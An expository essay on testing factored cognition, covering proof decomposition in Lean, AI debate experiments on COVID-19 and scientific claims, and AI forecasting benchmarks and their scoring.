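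Ought uses Sudoku as an example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve, and the checking can be divided among workers. A different worker can check each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and another can confirm that the given numbers are unchanged. If all of them approve, the solution is right, even though no worker has seen the whole grid.

Formal proofs make this possible for mathematics in general. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a precise language. It can also check the rest of a proof that has marked gaps. Suppose the worker at the root has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. He can propose two lemmas, which are smaller theorems used to prove the main one. The first is that n³ − n is divisible by 2, and the second is that it is divisible by 3. The proof assistant confirms that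 the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. Two other workers can then prove one lemma each without having to trust each other.

The proof assistant's check doesn't show that the split is good. The worker could propose the lemma that n³ − n is divisible by 12. The proof assistant would accept the step because the theorem follows from the lemma, but the lemma is false (for n = 2 the number is 6), so it can't be proved. The worker could also propose the theorem itself as a lemma, which is valid but makes no progress.

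Yang and colleagues describe a general scheme of this kind. A prover writes a proof, and a verifier marks it as correct, wrong or incomplete. If the proof is incomplete, the verifier lists the missing parts, and each one goes to a new prover. They use the scheme to illustrate their theory and don't test it.

In 2025 DeepSeek released a similar system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. To make its training data, a large general model sketched proofs and broke them into lemmas, which a much smaller model tried to prove. DeepSeek then trained the final model on the completed proofs to write whole proofs by itself. This training method resembles the one Christiano and colleagues used for shuffles, except that a model supplied the splits and a proof assistant checked the results. The final model solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from an American competition for university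 students.

Hilbert, a system Apple researchers presented later in 2025, keeps splitting problems while it works. If its prover fails on a theorem, a general model proposes lemmas, and the system splits any lemma the prover fails on. It solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems. The two scores don't measure the value of splitting at test time, because Hilbert also used other and stronger models. Measuring that would require running the same prover with the same amount of computation, with and without the lemmas.

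Both systems use a large general model to split the problem into lemmas and a smaller specialized one to do most of the proving. The proof assistant lets experimenters score the two jobs separately, by counting how many proposed splits are valid and how many of the lemmas the prover proves. It can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so a person still has to do that.

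## Products, disputed claims and forecasts

Ought explained factored evaluation using the choice between laser eye surgery and glasses, which a proof assistant can't help someone make. The decision involves three kinds of judgment. Choosing the option that suits a particular patient is like choosing a product. The advice against surgery rests on a factual claim about the risk of complications, and the advice in favour rests on a forecast that the operation will pay for itself over ten years.

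Ought's chain of easier questions runs from something a judge can check to something nobody can. The right-hand column shows the closest thing to ground truth that an experimenter could find for each question:

| Question in the chain | Possible ground truth |
|---|---|
| Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | The posts themselves |
| Which factors should a patient consider? | Rough agreement among eye specialists |
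| How do surgery and glasses compare on these factors? | Clinical trials for the risks, price lists for the costs |
| What should this patient do? | None |

Anyone who reads the posts can answer the first question, but the answer to the last depends on how much this patient minds wearing glasses. Tasks based on stories, papers and puzzles mostly use questions like the first. Questions about products, disputed claims and the future are closer to the ones Ought cared about, but experimenters have to get the answers from reviewers, fact-checkers or later events.

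### The verdict of a product reviewer

Suppose the task is to identify which of two pairs of headphones a professional reviewer recommended. Each worker reads a few customer comments or part of the specifications, and the tree's final answer has to match the reviewer's choice.

A reviewer who has worn both pairs of headphones for a week knows things that no worker can find out by reading. If the better-sounding pair becomes painful after an hour and no customer mentions it, the tree of workers will fail because the information is missing. The experimenter can prevent this by giving the workers the reviewer's notes and measurements without the verdict.

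The workers then still have to weigh the results, and the weights depend on taste. Suppose the reviewer gives pair A 9 out of 10 for sound and 5 for comfort, and pair B 6 for sound and 9 for comfort. If sound counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.8 to 6.9. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 7.8 to 6.6. B wins whenever sound counts for less than about 57%, and no fact about headphones determines what the weight should be. A question that describes the buyer, such as someone who wears headphones all day at work, leaves less to taste.

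Some published verdicts don't come from testing. Ben Frumin, editor in chief of the review site Wirecutter, told the Columbia Journalism Review that "most players in this space don't test products at all". An outlet that doesn't test probably relies on the same specifications and comments as the workers, so a tree that matches its verdict may only have repeated its guess. Many outlets also earn money when readers buy through their links, which gives them a reason to recommend what readers will buy, even if it isn't the best choice. Even for sites that do test, Longreads calls it impossible to say whether any product review these days is definitive.

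Reviews are also public, so the experiment needs new products and a check with the question alone.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

Scientists can label factual claims by comparing them with published research. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o screened the claims, checking, for example, that they were realistic, had plausible false versions and had answers that don't change over time. The team then selected 121 by hand.

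The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first said whether a claim was true. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half of the time. The judge then decided again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these percentages of correct verdicts:

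| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues write that debate helped mainstream judges more than sceptical ones, with gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points respectively. These gains are measured against scores after consultancy. Compared with their own first answers, both groups gained about 7 points from debate, but consultancy lowered the scores of mainstream judges and raised those of sceptical ones.

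Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in roughly 15% of sessions with either debate or consultancy. They switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debate sessions, which accounts for debate's advantage with these judges.

A judge's general view was also a poor guide to whether they could judge a particular claim, since the two groups started only about two to four points apart. For example, someone who trusts masks in general might wrongly reject a claim of the kind used, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks.

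The team tested climate claims only with AI judges, to see whether the results carried over to another subject. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge after debate, about the same as people. It scored 78.5% when it played the human participants, with their backgrounds and beliefs, and the debaters knew whom it was playing.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each of the 507 human judges took part only once. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and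 48.8% after.

The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges. At that size, the margin of error on the 57.6% is about 10 points, a range that includes the 50% expected from random guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, so judges who guessed again would have improved too. The result is encouraging but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests.

The models were much more accurate on these subjects. Before the debate, GPT-5.2 scored 84.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85.3%. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79.0%, although the drop wasn't statistically significant.

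Neither study tests a tree, because one judge follows the whole debate. But both show how to handle workers who already have opinions. Each judge answers before getting any help, and that answer serves as the single-worker baseline.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose the labels on a set of yes-or-no questions are right with probability q, and the tree is right with probability t. If their errors are independent, the tree matches the label with probability

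q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − t)

With labels that are 90% accurate, a tree that is actually right 80% of the time scores 74%. Questions that the tree and the labels both get right contribute 72 points, and questions that both get wrong contribute 2. A perfect tree scores 90%, while random guessing still scores 50%.

Wrong labels also make gains look smaller. A gain from 70% to 80% looks like a gain from 66% to 74%. By the earlier formula, detecting it takes about 510 questions per condition, compared with about 290 if every label is right.

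An experimenter who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for the errors. If a tenth of the COVID-19 labels were wrong, the 70.1% after debate would correspond to a true accuracy of (70.1 − 10) ÷ 80, or about 75%. Two people can label the same questions to estimate the error rate. If they are equally accurate, err independently and agree on 82% of the questions, each is right 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and the labels they agree on are right almost 99% of the time. But the questions they disagree on are probably the hardest, so dropping them makes the set easier.

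None of this works if the tree and the labels make the same mistakes. Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong and the tree is right 80% of the time. If the tree repeats every error in the labels, it scores 90% against them. If it answers all the mislabeled questions correctly, it scores only 70%. A tree that avoids a common mistake can therefore score lower than a worker who repeats it. This is a danger with disputed claims, because fact-checkers and workers may have read the same outdated article. The danger is greater with products, because reviewers can read each other's reviews.

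### Scoring a probability

With a forecast, the event itself supplies the label, but the forecaster usually gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The standard measure is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), the score is

(p − o)²

The final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes.

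In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch estimates a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The forecast's squared error will be 0.07² = 0.0049 if the rate doesn't halve by then and 0.93² = 0.8649 if it does.

The score also depends on confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 55% and 95% make the same yes-or-no prediction. They score 0.2025 and 0.0025 if the event happens, and 0.3025 and 0.9025 if it doesn't.

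FutureSearch's system based its forecast on a chain of four requirements. Somebody has to develop a treatment that works against more than 200 viruses, bring it to market in time and persuade people to use it, and somebody has to measure the decline. If each requirement had a 50% chance of being met, all four would be met about 6% of the time.

A tree could give each requirement to a different worker, but the workers need conditional questions. For example, a treatment might have a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of being adopted overall, but an 80% chance of being adopted if it works, since people are more likely to adopt something that works. The chance that it both works and is adopted is then 40%, not the 25% found by multiplying the two overall chances. A worker asked only about adoption can't know whether to estimate the overall chance or the chance given that the treatment works.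 The same problem occurred in the letter-picking problem when a subquestion left out which letters were already gone.

### One event says little about a probability

The 7% forecast will be hard to judge even in 2040, because if the rate of colds doesn't halve, forecasts of 2% and 15% will look good too.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% and another says 60%. If it happens, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.16. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.36. So the better forecaster gets the worse score three times out of ten, and leads by only 0.01 on average. Reliably detecting a lead that small takes about 660 independent questions of this kind, even when both forecasters answer the same ones.

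Forecasts also have no full-information ceiling, because nobody knows the true probability. An experimenter can compare a tree with skilled people or a betting market, but can't tell how much better the tree could have done.

### Forecasts split into subquestions

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested whether splitting a question into subquestions improves forecasts. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether NATO forces would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory. For 500 of these, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast from all the material. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them.

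Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but when they redrew the 500 questions at random many times, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the draws, just short of the usual 95%. The gain may also come from having more information, because the subquestions added research, most of it done two days after the original research. They did not compare this with the same amount of extra research on the undivided question.

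They also split the score into two parts. Calibration measures whether events forecast at 30%, for example, happen 30% of the time. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. With subquestions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. All the models had tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and the subquestions may have mainly corrected this. Lowering all the forecasts a little might have had much the same effect without the subquestions.

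A useful split also depends on asking the right subquestions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event many times and looked for points of disagreement that could have changed the conclusion. They then checked whether a model could identify these points in advance. On whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the model named the airline's cash reserves. But cash reserves don't explain why the forecasts differ if every forecast makes the same assumption about them. The forecasts might instead differ on how much a rival's recent bankruptcy matters.

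Across 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus and 59 basketball games, the predicted points matched the actual ones less often than a random reshuffling would. The predicting model hadn't seen the search results used in the Metaculus forecasts, but it had read the same reports used in the basketball forecasts and still did badly. This suggests that a worker at the root will often ask subquestions about matters that wouldn't change the forecast. The model's subquestions may still have been useful, because a point on which all forecasts agree can decide the event.

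According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary forecasts. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement. Conditional subquestions are also hard to score, because the experimenter gets an answer only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 30% chance, about seven in ten subquestions never get an answer.

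### Where models stand in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. In an earlier update, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

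The top system, from Cassi AI, generates subquestions and search queries, collects recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A system can therefore split questions and still forecast excellently, but it's unclear how much the splitting contributes because the system does many other things.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute lists this among its own caveats and plans a new round for autumn 2026.

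*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that forecasters can do well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price. About half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the price, which is roughly the market's estimate of the probability. On the benchmark's current scale, constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect ones score 100. On market questions, the benchmark's own test models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An experimenter who shows workers a market price therefore has to use that price as the baseline.

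Other comparisons also show a narrow gap. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots on Metaculus was about 20 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, the bots were only 1.25 points behind on 99 questions in spring 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI system won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time that September, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

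### Waiting for answers or using past events

Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in between, but the team could still include it because they had saved GPT-5's research, and the new model could forecast from that material with the date set back. Researchers testing trees can save what the workers read in the same way, but a tree that generates new subquestions needs new searches, which may return later news.

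Testing on past events avoids the wait, but the outcome can leak. A model may have read about it in training, or a search may return a page updated afterwards. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims that models beat superforecasters on past questions. Developers also rerun their systems on snapshots of old data to see which changes would have helped. Even with perfect snapshots, this can fit a system to those particular events, a problem Ought also faced when it repaired its trees.

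The Forecasting Research Institute is trying a different solution, according to Astral Codex Ten. It uses the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can replay a saved game many times. After 1,000 replays, they would know the probability of an event to within about 3 percentage points and could score a forecast against that probability instead of a single outcome. They can also change one thing in the saved game to test a conditional forecast. However, a game is less realistic than the news.

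Recorded outcomes can be wrong too. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their automatic resolutions. Two had the wrong answer, and two should have been thrown out because the question couldn't be resolved. Questions about something that didn't happen were particularly difficult, since a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened. Such mistakes can greatly worsen a Brier score. A forecaster who always puts 90% on what happens should score 0.01. If 5% of the outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, the score rises to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05.

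### Realistic questions with weak labels

The main argument for these tasks is that they require what factored cognition is supposed to provide. Workers have to decide which considerations matter, find evidence and weigh it, and no single text contains the answer. A tree that can only count lines in a list will fail. The answers to forecasting questions about new events also can't be in any model's training data, and Bosse and colleagues showed that automatic systems can write such questions in large numbers. If label errors are independent of the workers' errors, using many questions offsets most of the effect of the label errors.

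The main argument against these tasks is that failures are hard to explain. Ought had this problem even with film reviews, whose full text it could reread. If a tree gives a bad forecast, the cause could be the split, a missing fact, a wrong subanswer or bad luck. In a Fermi problem, an experimenter can supply exact values for the parts and see whether the answer improves, but this doesn't work for a forecast that depends on something like the probability that people will adopt a cold treatment, because nobody can supply the exact value.

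The argument against these tasks seems stronger while someone is developing a method and needs to know which step went wrong. It is weaker once the method has worked on tasks with certain answers and the remaining question is whether it also works on something people care about. Forecasts are the best of the three for that purpose, because the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Product verdicts are the worst, because a tree can lose points for weighing comfort and sound differently from the reviewer.
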